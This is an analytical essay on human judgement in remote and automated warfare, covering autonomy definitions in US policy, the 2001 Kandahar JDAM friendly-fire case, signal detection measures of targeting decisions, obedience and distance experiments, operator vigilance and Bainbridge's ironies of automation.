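# Human judgement in remote and automated warfare: distance, information overload and reliance on displays

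## Where human judgement enters remote and automated warfare

Remote warfare is the use of force by people who are far from the target or know it mainly through sensors. In automated warfare, machines do part of the work of finding, choosing and firing at targets. The two now usually occur together. A drone crew on another continent watches video of a road while software outlines the vehicles on it, and an air-defence crew watches symbols that a computer has labelled hostile or friendly. People still decide, or share in deciding, whom to attack. How well they do so may depend on their distance from the fighting, the number of machines and data streams each person handles, and how much they rely on automated displays.

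Militaries have long handed parts of targeting to machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, begins with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated the release point for the bombardier. Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam let an operator mark the target with a beam. The JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition), introduced in the late 1990s, is a kit that adds satellite and inertial guidance to an ordinary bomb, so the operator only has to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area, and the weapon searches that area for a match.

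### One strike, step by step

In an attack on a truck carrying fighters, a lookout once detected the truck by hearing its engine or seeing its dust. Now software alerts the operator when a radar return or a moving patch in a video frame crosses a threshold that engineers chose, and the operator never sees signals that stay below it.

Then somebody has to identify the truck. A soldier at a checkpoint can look at faces and hands, listen to voices and shout a challenge. A drone crew sees shapes from above, perhaps with a software label beside them. If the contact is an aircraft, the operator sees a symbol with a speed, a height and the result of an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. The standard before a strike is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful military one.

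The law of war obliges an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Someone at the scene judges whether an attack meets these requirements from what they can see, while a remote commander may work from a map, a casualty estimate and a ranked list. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that such ranking and filtering partly settle the decision before the human starts to think about it. They present no data, but experiments can test the mechanism they describe.

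A rifleman can decide not to fire up to the last moment, but a guided weapon strikes seconds or minutes after the decision, and a child may walk into view in that time. Sometimes software also completes the selection of the target. Many drones in the war in Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators steered the drone to the station, and software on board then selected the object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from the computer and software in the wreckage.

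The last stage is damage assessment. Infantry can walk over the ground after an attack, but a remote crew can count only what it sees from above, and smoke and roofs can block its view. Annett and Giordano note that the data systems that informed the decision also filter its results, so people infer the outcome instead of observing it. Unless someone checks on the ground, a system that listed a family as fighters before a strike may well list them as dead fighters afterwards.

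### Control, awareness and overload

Military writers describe the human's place in this sequence as "in the loop" if the system does not fire until a person approves, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself unless a person stops it. According to Outlook India, these are not agreed legal categories, and real control depends on the system's design, how a force uses the weapon and whether the operator can step in before the attack.

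US policy takes its terms from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once active, selects and engages targets without further intervention, and it counts as operator-supervised if a person can break off the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. One particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not, so an officer who sends a weapon to hunt any tank of that model has not selected a target in the directive's sense. A person can formally be in the loop and still contribute very little, because a weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets, even though software may find, track, identify and rank the candidates, time the shot and guide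 the missile.

Much of the operator's work is now supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed. Kahn gives a case where this works better than manual control. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do. The Navy instructs them in its manual to stay out of the loop while monitoring closely. Kahn concludes that a human in front of a machine is not in itself a safeguard. That seems right, although engineers can compute the correct answer for a catapult launch in advance, and they often cannot do the same for the question of whether the men beside a truck are fighters.

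A supervisor needs situational awareness, an accurate and current understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Supervisors can lose it through information overload, when more information arrives than a person or team can use in the time available and decisions get worse. They can also lose it through automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it did not flag. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement.

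### Three conditions that can come apart

Remoteness here means the separation of the person who decides to use force from the place where it lands, either in physical distance or in what that person can sense and feel. It may or may not bring moral distance, a weakened sense of the target as a person or of oneself as the cause of the harm. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates received by radio is remote, but may have only one task and no automated display. An infantry officer listening to three radios at once during a street fight has too much information but is not remote. The crews of the Patriot air-defence missiles that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 depended on their consoles even though they were inside the war zone.

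A typical drone operation combines distance, information overload and reliance on displays, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. If a crew that handles four drones through a software filter makes more mistakes than an infantry squad, distance may not be a cause.

One well-known accident shows the role of the display almost in isolation. On 5 December 2001 a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM near American troops and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* said that the explosion, about 100 metres from the friendly forces, killed three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan fighters and wounded 19 Americans. The cause was not yet known, and three weeks later StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) still listed four possibilities: wrong coordinates, jammed fins, a satellite signal lost in a deep valley, and a miscalculated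 elevation.

The lasting explanation for the friendly fire bombing appeared in March 2002. An Air Force controller on the front line was using a handheld GPS receiver to find the position of a Taliban outpost. According to StrategyPage's (2002) reconstruction, he obtained the position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the Air Force bomber. He then replaced the receiver's low battery. He did not know that the receiver calculates its own position whenever it starts up, so he gave the B-52 his own coordinates. Backspace's *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), a repost of a press report from the time, gives the same account, except that the bomb lands on a command post where the future Afghan leader Hamid Karzai was present.

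The press account relied on an unnamed senior defence official, and US Central Command, which ran the war, had not publicly explained the mix-up. StrategyPage may have drawn on the same official, in which case the two accounts do not confirm each other. Neither fits well with the 100 metres given in the first briefing. Time's later *The Curse of Friendly Fire* says that the receiver itself transmitted the aim point to the bomber. The difference matters because in the 2002 accounts a person handled the wrong numbers and had a chance to check them. Those accounts are more detailed and closer to the event, and the battery story is probably correct.

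If this account is right, the receiver worked as its designers intended, but a target's position and the user's position looked alike on its screen. The change of format may have made the error harder to notice, since the controller had just seen the digits change for a good reason and had less cause to question a second change. He was very close to the fighting, but the bomber crew, high above, had only the coordinates to go on.

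### What counts as good judgement

"Quality of judgement" covers at least four abilities: identifying the target correctly, holding fire when the evidence is too weak, weighing harm to civilians, and stopping a machine in time when it goes wrong. The number of enemies killed does not measure any of these abilities.

Identification and restraint are easy to confuse, and psychologists separate them with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of hostile contacts that an operator calls hostile, and F the share of friendly or civilian contacts that the operator also calls hostile. The function z turns each share into a point on the standard normal curve. Then

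d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the operator tells the two kinds apart, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

measures how reluctant the operator is to call anything hostile. (The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of contact.) Suppose operator A has H = 0.90 and F = 0.20, and operator B has H = 0.70 and F = 0.05. Their d′ is almost the same, 2.12 and 2.17. But c is −0.22 for A and 0.56 for B, so B sees no better than A in any important degree and simply demands more evidence. Now give each of them 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. A finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly condemns 198 others. B finds 7 and wrongly condemns about 50.

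Whether restraint is the better judgement depends on how the harm of missing an attacker compares with the harm of killing a bystander, and no formula settles that comparison. The Department of Defense's definition of failure reflects this, because it says that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging.

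Judgements about how to weigh civilian harm can't be checked against a correct answer, but researchers can study them in other ways. They can change the number of bystanders in otherwise identical scenarios and see whether decisions change. They can also compare casualty estimates with what investigators later found on the ground, or give the same file to experienced commanders and lawyers without revealing the outcome of the strike. The outcome should be hidden because whether civilians died doesn't reliably show how careful the decision was.

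To intervene, a supervisor has to notice the error, decide and act before the weapon passes the point where anyone can stop it. The natural measure is the share of machine errors that the supervisor stops in time. It has to be reported with the share of correct machine actions that the supervisor wrongly blocks, because a supervisor who blocked everything would otherwise score perfectly.

All of these scores should be compared with those of soldiers close to the fighting who face a similar choice. Those soldiers hear and see more, but they may be exhausted and afraid that they are about to die. They have long made mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* cites the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson, whose own troops shot him in the American Civil War. Errors also happen when an aircrew is working with someone on the spot. In June 2014 a bomb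 from a B-1B killed five American soldiers and one Afghan, and StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2014) reports that the Air Force blamed misunderstandings between the aircrew and the controller on the ground.

These friendly-fire cases show only that being near a target does not guarantee a correct decision. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted how often soldiers correctly held their fire. They also provide little evidence about mistakes involving civilians, which are investigated less. A fair test would give near and remote decision-makers the same targets, rules and amount of time to decide.

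### What official rules require

Official rules use none of these measures. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, calls for weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version again left the phrase unexplained. The directive is more concrete about the interface, which trained operators must be able to understand readily. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A receiver that replaced the target's position with its user's without telling the user would not meet the feedback requirement.

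The directive allows weapons that select and engage targets on their own, although Annett and Giordano read it as mandating human involvement in every engagement. Senior officials must usually approve such weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks on bases, vehicles and ships. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

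The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. Whether the Pentagon has issued the new version is unconfirmed. CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as the weapon system, which is sensible given how much happens before anyone fires.

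American targeting doctrine has moved towards the on-the-loop arrangement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In October the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only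 ten of more than 300 projects, but the finding matters because an on-the-loop arrangement relies on monitoring.

Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states should train the people who use or approve military AI and autonomous systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it is unconfirmed how actively the United States still promotes it in late 2026.

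The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. The report still refers to judgement and control, but states disagree about what those references require. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

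The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out campaigners' request for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States, Israel and Russia were among the states opposed to a quick move to binding rules, Mother Jones reports. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

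## Does distance make killing easier? Theory and laboratory experiments

A common objection to remote weapons is that they make killing too easy. This objection is based on two premises: that people are reluctant to kill when they perceive the victim as a person, with a face, a voice and a body that can be hurt, and that distance weakens that perception. If both are true, someone far from the target is less reluctant to kill.

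The argument also holds only if this reluctance does much to restrain soldiers. A crew that holds fire because the rules forbid the shot, or because a commander has not approved it, could lose all its reluctance and still make the same decisions. Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only the willingness to fire. In signal detection theory, it predicts a lower c, the measure of caution, but d′, the measure of the ability to tell a fighter from a farmer, could stay the same.

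### From fists to screens

In a fist fight, each man sees, hears and smells his opponent and feels him hit back, so it is hard to forget that the opponent is a person. In *Drones, information technology, and distance*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2013) describes the history of weapons as the gradual loss of this contact, from thrown stones through guns to bombers and drones. The crew of the Enola Gay saw a flash and a mushroom cloud over Hiroshima but none of the people underneath. William Parsons, who armed the bomb, said he had felt no particular emotion about what was coming. Coeckelbergh thinks the problem is partly a lack of knowledge. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an act only if they know what they are doing, and a crew that cannot see its victims knows this only in part.

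In *On Killing* (1995), the military historian and psychologist Dave Grossman plotted resistance to killing against distance. On his curve, resistance is highest at the range of hands, knives and bayonets, falls through pistol, grenade and rifle range, and is lowest for bomber crews and artillery. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) says that Grossman reported significant refusals in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none at long range. He also thought that a video screen or thermal sight creates another kind of distance.

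The evidence for Grossman's curve is weaker than the curve suggests. Grossman relied on the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall collected the data for that figure. Comparing ranges is also difficult because a man with a bayonet is in far more danger than a gunner miles behind the front, and may hang back out of fear. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Coeckelbergh quotes, lists fear of being killed and resistance to killing as separate obstacles, and distance reduces both. Gunners and bomber crews also work in teams, where a refusal is hard to hide. The curve could therefore look much the same even if soldiers felt no special reluctance to kill someone they could see.

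Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to software. She uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated process that lets people distance themselves morally from their own actions. The user sees less of the consequences and may also come to feel that the computer made the decision. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment of a very ill patient is futile. Its designers meant it only to advise, but a busy doctor could come to feel that the computer had switched off the life support. Another example is a military planning tool whose help function was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings presents moral buffers as a risk for designers to consider, but she did not test whether any design feature changed people's decisions.

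### Milgram's shocks

The best-known experimental support comes from the obedience studies that Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked Milgram's handwritten data sheets and pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants. Four of the versions differed in how close the learner was to the participant.

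| Position of the learner | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 |
| Same room | 16 of 40 |
| Same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |

Cummings cites a refusal rate of 70% when the learner was in sight and 35% when the learner was out of contact. The 70% comes from the version in which participants had to hold the learner's hand down. The rate was 60% when the learner was only in the same room. Hearing the learner's cries through a wall made almost no difference to the refusal rate, and the largest change came when the learner was in the room.

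In Milgram's obedience experiments, orders mattered more than distance. When participants chose the shock level themselves, with the learner still in the next room, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. Distance made people less likely to resist an order, but it did not make them cruel when they were free to choose. In another version, the participant read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 carried on to the end. A drone crew divides its work similarly, with one person flying the aircraft, another operating the camera and others approving the strike.

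Milgram's data have well-known faults. He ran the versions one after another with small groups. Haslam and colleagues add that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from the published script. Even so, after allowing for the other differences between versions, Haslam and colleagues found that participants who were closer to the learner obeyed less.

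Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb removed one of these faults by assigning 160 people at random to four arrangements of the rooms. For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. According to their employer, SWPS University, 70 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction when the learner was in another room, and 57 of 80 did so when the learner was in the same room. The experimenter's position mattered too, with 69 of 80 obeying fully when the experimenter was present and 59 of 80 when the experimenter sat elsewhere. (The two pairs of figures give totals that differ by one person, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

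Obedience was highest when the experimenter was close and the learner was out of the room. A drone crew with a supervisor nearby and a target on another continent is in a similar position. The learner's absence raised full obedience by about 16 percentage points, a moderate effect. Greater obedience reflects worse judgement only if the order was a bad one.

### What cameras and safety give back

The premise that distance weakens perception fits the crew of the Enola Gay better than drone crews, who spend most of their time on surveillance. Coeckelbergh argues that surveillance lets drone crews imagine the lives of the people below and build a story around them, so that the opponent has a face and a body again. He calls this "empathic bridging". He relies on what pilots and commanders have told the press, and he accepts that bridging does not generally stop a crew from killing.

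Bridging presumably takes time, so it should help a man the crew has watched for a week more than a passer-by who enters the picture a minute before impact, though the passer-by is more likely to be innocent. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) points out that many remote operators struggle with having killed. This suggests that a screen doesn't reliably keep the victim at an emotional distance, but a person can fire too readily and still suffer for it afterwards.

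The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that militaries have a duty to use drones where these protect their own soldiers. He and others who share his view think safety makes restraint easier. A soldier who may be shot at any second has a reason to fire first. Nobody can shoot at the drone crew, so it can wait for a clearer view, ask for advice or let a doubtful target go. In signal detection terms, extra time should raise sensitivity (d′) because the crew gathers more evidence, and safety should raise the criterion for firing (c) because a missed enemy no longer threatens the person who decides.

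This is a good argument about danger to the crew itself, but it is weaker when other people are in danger. A crew supporting infantry under fire knows that soldiers may die if it delays. Crews also have little time when a target is about to drive away. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that just-war arguments for using remote systems also rest partly on the hope of sparing operators guilt and trauma, which research on drone crews contradicts. That objection does not affect the claim about restraint. Strike records are needed to establish whether drone crews kill fewer civilians than pilots in cockpits, because laboratory experiments can test only parts of the reasoning.

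### Ladybugs, blurred faces and medical advice

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues designed an experiment to make students believe they were killing ladybugs. The team told 317 undergraduates that the study involved a machine for killing ladybugs, and an assistant demonstrated how a conveyor belt fed the insects into a grinder inside a black box. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. The grinder was fake, and no ladybugs were harmed. The team chose ladybugs because people find them cute or lucky and would hesitate to kill them.

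One group of students sat two feet from the machine. The others sat in a different room, where they saw and heard it over a video link. Half of these remote students believed the machine was in the same building, and half believed it was in a laboratory across the country. The students beside the machine killed fewer ladybugs than the remote students did. Believing the machine was across the country rather than in the same building made no significant difference. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than spatial distance. Pacific Standard reported the direction of the effect but not its size.

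Every remote student was both out of the room and looking at a screen, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distance from that of the screen. The non-significant difference between "another room" and "another state" does not prove that the two have the same effect. The experiment could have missed a smaller difference, particularly because only the remote students took part in that comparison. It also measured willingness to kill ladybugs and did not require students to tell a legitimate target from a forbidden one.

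Experiments with blurred faces come closer to isolating the effect of perception from that of physical distance. Nautilus reports three in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. In the third, the players saw each other on a video call, with faces either blurred or clear, so the distance between them need not have changed. People divided the money more selfishly when their partner's face was blurred. A drone camera has a similar effect to a blur, because the crew looks down on bodies and seldom sees a face. But keeping extra money is a very small harm compared with killing.

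Video had a less consistent effect in a 2015 experiment on medical advice. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish asked participants to advise a young woman either across a table or by video call. She worked for the researchers and presented two prepared problems. For an abnormality in her abdominal wall, she could choose a painless treatment with a 20 to 25% chance of recurrence, or a very painful one, without anaesthetic, with almost no chance of recurrence. For a severe allergy, she could add a drug that had an 85% chance of giving her two more symptom-free years and a 15% chance of giving her two fewer.

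Over the whole sample, video made no significant difference to the advice. It made a significant difference only among people whom the researchers classed as having an "interdependent self-construal", meaning that they define themselves more through their relationships than through their individual traits. In this group, 91% recommended the painful treatment when they saw the woman on video, against 44% face to face. For the extra drug, the figures were 100% and 66%. They also reported weaker feelings for the woman when they saw her on video.

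These numbers are fragile. Lee and colleagues started with 74 people and dropped 28 who suspected the set-up or failed an attention check, leaving 46 across four groups, about a dozen in each. If suspicion was more common in one condition, dropping the suspicious people undid part of the random assignment. The label for the affected group is also imprecise, because the group is the half of the sample that scored lower on a scale of independence.

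The advice given over video was not clearly worse, either. On average the extra drug adds 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.4 symptom-free years, and the painful treatment almost always works permanently. Participants on video also reported putting more effort into the case, which fits Strawser's side of the argument better than Grossman's. Someone who feels less for a patient may give colder advice that is still good. The same could be true of a crew whose job is to weigh known facts, but crews often don't know the facts.

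### The second person in the farmhouse

A crew watching from above often sees a person near the target without knowing who it is. The crew's assumptions about that person may matter more than its feelings. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reported five studies of this problem with a total of 2,204 participants. Most participants read about an American pilot in Iraq who could fire a missile at a farmhouse. The missile would kill a man known for making chemical weapons for the jihadist group ISIS and a second person inside.

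The first study, in 2016, had 464 American participants and used seven descriptions of the second person. The share of participants who wanted the pilot to fire was 24.2% when he was an innocent farmer, 77.9% when he was another ISIS soldier, and 58.5% when the text gave no information about him. That last figure is much closer to the one for the soldier than to the one for the farmer. A repeat in 2020 with 271 Americans produced a similar pattern. Of the 37 people in the repeat who read about an unidentified man, 18 chose to fire, and 5 of those 18 gave the reason that he was probably with ISIS.

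Danielson and colleagues then asked 93 people directly whether the unidentified man belonged to ISIS. Of these, 61% thought he did, and the average estimate of the probability was 57.6%. The researchers treat 50% as the unbiased answer and conclude that people presume guilt. That conclusion is too strong, because nothing makes 50% the correct estimate for a man in a weapon-maker's farmhouse, and 57.6% is not far above it. The split between participants is more informative. Those who favoured the strike put the probability at 71% on average, compared with 46% among those who opposed it. Suspicion may have led some people to favour the strike, while others may have thought the man more likely to belong to ISIS because they already wanted to strike.

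Another 297 Americans read a version that stated the probability that the bystander was a civilian. When it was 50%, 40% of them wanted the pilot to fire, and when it was 100%, about 30% did. Patriotism does not seem to explain the results, because answers did not differ significantly when the war was between two invented countries. People who agreed with "total war", the idea that everything is fair game in wartime, were more likely to support bombing, whoever the bystander was.

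The British results were different. Among 297 participants, only 32.5% of those who read about an unidentified man wanted the pilot to fire, which was not significantly higher than for any other kind of bystander. Only 37% of those who read about him thought he belonged to ISIS. British participants also agreed less with total war, which may explain the difference, though the evidence for this is only correlational. The habit of treating an unknown person in a war zone as an enemy is not universal, so training or rules might change it where it exists.

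None of these studies varied distance, but they matter for remote warfare because distance makes people harder to identify. When a crew takes an unknown man for a fighter, it also leaves him out of its estimate of civilian harm, so a strike can seem proportionate even to people who care a great deal about civilians. More sympathy would not prevent this mistake. The crew would need better information or a rule to count unknown people as civilians.

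The studies also bear on the argument from safety. Danielson and colleagues cite earlier research in which threatening surroundings made people more inclined to see others as dangerous, which supports the claim that fear harms judgement. Their own participants, however, answered an online survey and were in no danger from ISIS. Safety alone did not ensure restraint, since more than half of the first American sample still chose to fire on a man they knew nothing about. But the survey offered only firing or refusing, and Strawser's argument depends on the option to wait and look again.

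### From students to trained crews

Researchers use insects in such experiments because experiments that kill people are not permitted. Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff found in their own bug-killing study that killing escalates as people repeat it. According to The Psychologist, they hoped only that such results might help researchers ask better questions about killing people. The ladybug experiment deserves about the same weight, because a student deciding once, alone, about a harmless insect is in a different position from a crew that decides many times, under orders, about people its own side has described as dangerous.

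These differences could make the effect of distance smaller or larger. Training may wear down a recruit's reluctance before the first strike, which would leave less for distance to remove. Rules of engagement may also restrain soldiers in the way that sympathy restrains untrained people. But if killing escalates with repetition, a single laboratory session will understate what happens over a tour of duty.

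The little evidence on training is mixed. Danielson and colleagues cite research in which trained police officers showed less racial bias than civilians when deciding whether to shoot. But in their own data, people with ties to the military were more likely to favour firing on the unidentified man. People with such ties have not necessarily been trained in target identification, so this result does not show how a qualified crew would choose.

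The result of the obedience experiments is the most likely of all these to carry over to warfare. Two separate sets of experiments found it, one of them randomised, and a crew, like Milgram's participants, acts on instructions to harm someone else. The size of the effect will not carry over, and nobody can use a 16-point difference in a Polish laboratory to estimate the number of wrongful strikes. There is much less reason to worry about physical distance itself. Only Rutchick's team varied it separately, and they found no significant effect. If what matters is how much of the victim a person perceives, a bomber crew directly overhead may be more remote from the people below than a drone crew on another continent.

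## Models of how much one operator can monitor

A drone camera can bring a crew closer to the people below only while someone is paying attention to the picture. Crews have to watch for hours, and increasingly they monitor several aircraft at once. Psychologists and engineers have tried to predict when attention fails and how many machines one person can monitor. Some of their models rest on decades of experiments, while others are only a rough curve or a simple calculation with optimistic assumptions.

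### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for faint blips. Although well trained and motivated, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His subjects watched a simulated radar display for two hours, and the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Experiments with many other tasks have since found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

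*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes newer experiments in which greater interest and motivation did slow the decline. That may not help drone crews much, since they already know that lives depend on them, as the radar observers did.

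Psychologists still disagree about why watchers detect fewer signals as a shift goes on. Watchers may lose sensitivity (a lower d′) or grow more reluctant to report a signal (a higher c), and experiments published in 1963 reached opposite answers. The two are hard to separate because people in these tests rarely raise false alarms. A false-alarm rate close to zero can't fall much further, so growing reluctance reduces only the correct detections, and the usual formulas then give a lower d′ even if sensitivity hasn't changed. McCarley and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, attribute the decline to reluctance, lapses of attention and guessing, not to lost sensitivity. If they are right, a watcher late in a shift can still tell a signal from the background but has stopped looking or stopped expecting one. Low expectations are reasonable in a crew that has watched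 an empty road for five hours, because almost nothing happens there.

This kind of reluctance differs from restraint about firing, because a signal in a vigilance task is anything the watcher should notice. A reluctant watcher may miss a child entering a courtyard as easily as a man carrying a rocket launcher.

The half-hour limit does not apply to every task. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes a dispute about the cause of the decline. The psychologist Peter Hancock blames dull laboratory displays. Joel Warm thought that automation makes the decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns operators into monitors. The evidence on more demanding displays is mixed. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for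 several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. In an experiment for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, 48 men watched a radar-like screen for two hours. Their responses slowed over time when the screen held 16 targets, but not when it held 4 or 8.

Drone work has many of the features that make lapses in attention likely. Shifts on the Predator, an armed American drone, could last 12 hours, and operators spent most of that time watching and waiting, MIT News reported in 2012. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* tested a milder version, a four-hour simulation that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants generally became less able to direct their attention over the four hours. They also responded faster to prompts from the system, so a quick response is poor evidence that an operator was watching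 beforehand.

### Too little work and too much

Textbooks often explain both boredom and overload with a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Performance is poor when people are drowsy, best when they are alert, and poor again when they are under great stress. The curve is called the Yerkes-Dodson law, after two American psychologists who published their work in 1908. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan redraw it with workload on the horizontal axis and use it to warn about information overload in military networks.

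The original study provides little support for this use. As Hancock and Ganey (2003) point out in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, it dealt with how animals learn under compulsion and is only tangentially related to human performance under stress. *From law to folklore* also finds the evidence for the law inadequate. Better evidence comes from researchers at the University of Amsterdam (2024), who measured arousal by pupil size during visual and auditory decision tasks and found that people performed best when moderately aroused. But arousal differs from workload, since people can be frightened with nothing to do or calm when very busy.

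A commander also can't use the workload version of the curve to decide how many screens to give each person. Cummings and colleagues concede that the point of overload is hard to predict because it depends on the task, the automation, the pace of events, training and experience. If the peak can move that much, almost any result can be made to fit the curve afterwards.

The curve's account of what happens on either side of the peak is easier to defend. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time. They fixed on several wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit. Overload can therefore make people confidently wrong as well as slow. The curve also leaves out the order of events. Military work often consists of long inactivity followed by a burst of urgent decisions, so an operator may go from too little work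 to too much within a minute and have to work out what is happening when there is least time to do so.

### The person kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that change is so hard. She wrote mainly about factories and chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. The operator then has to monitor a machine that usually works and take over when it fails.

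Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may lose proficiency. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal. They also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

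A company installs a computer because the computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, then asks a person to check its decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

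Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, and how strongly it applies depends on whether the operator can safely stop. She writes that a plant that can shut down cheaply should do so, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. A planned strike on a house is usually more like the plant, because the reviewer can refuse and nothing irreversible happens. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile has no such option. Skill still matters when the reviewer can refuse. An analyst who identified vehicles by eye for years may notice a wrong software label more readily than a successor who has only confirmed labels and has less to compare them with. Bainbridge reported a similar concern, that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work.

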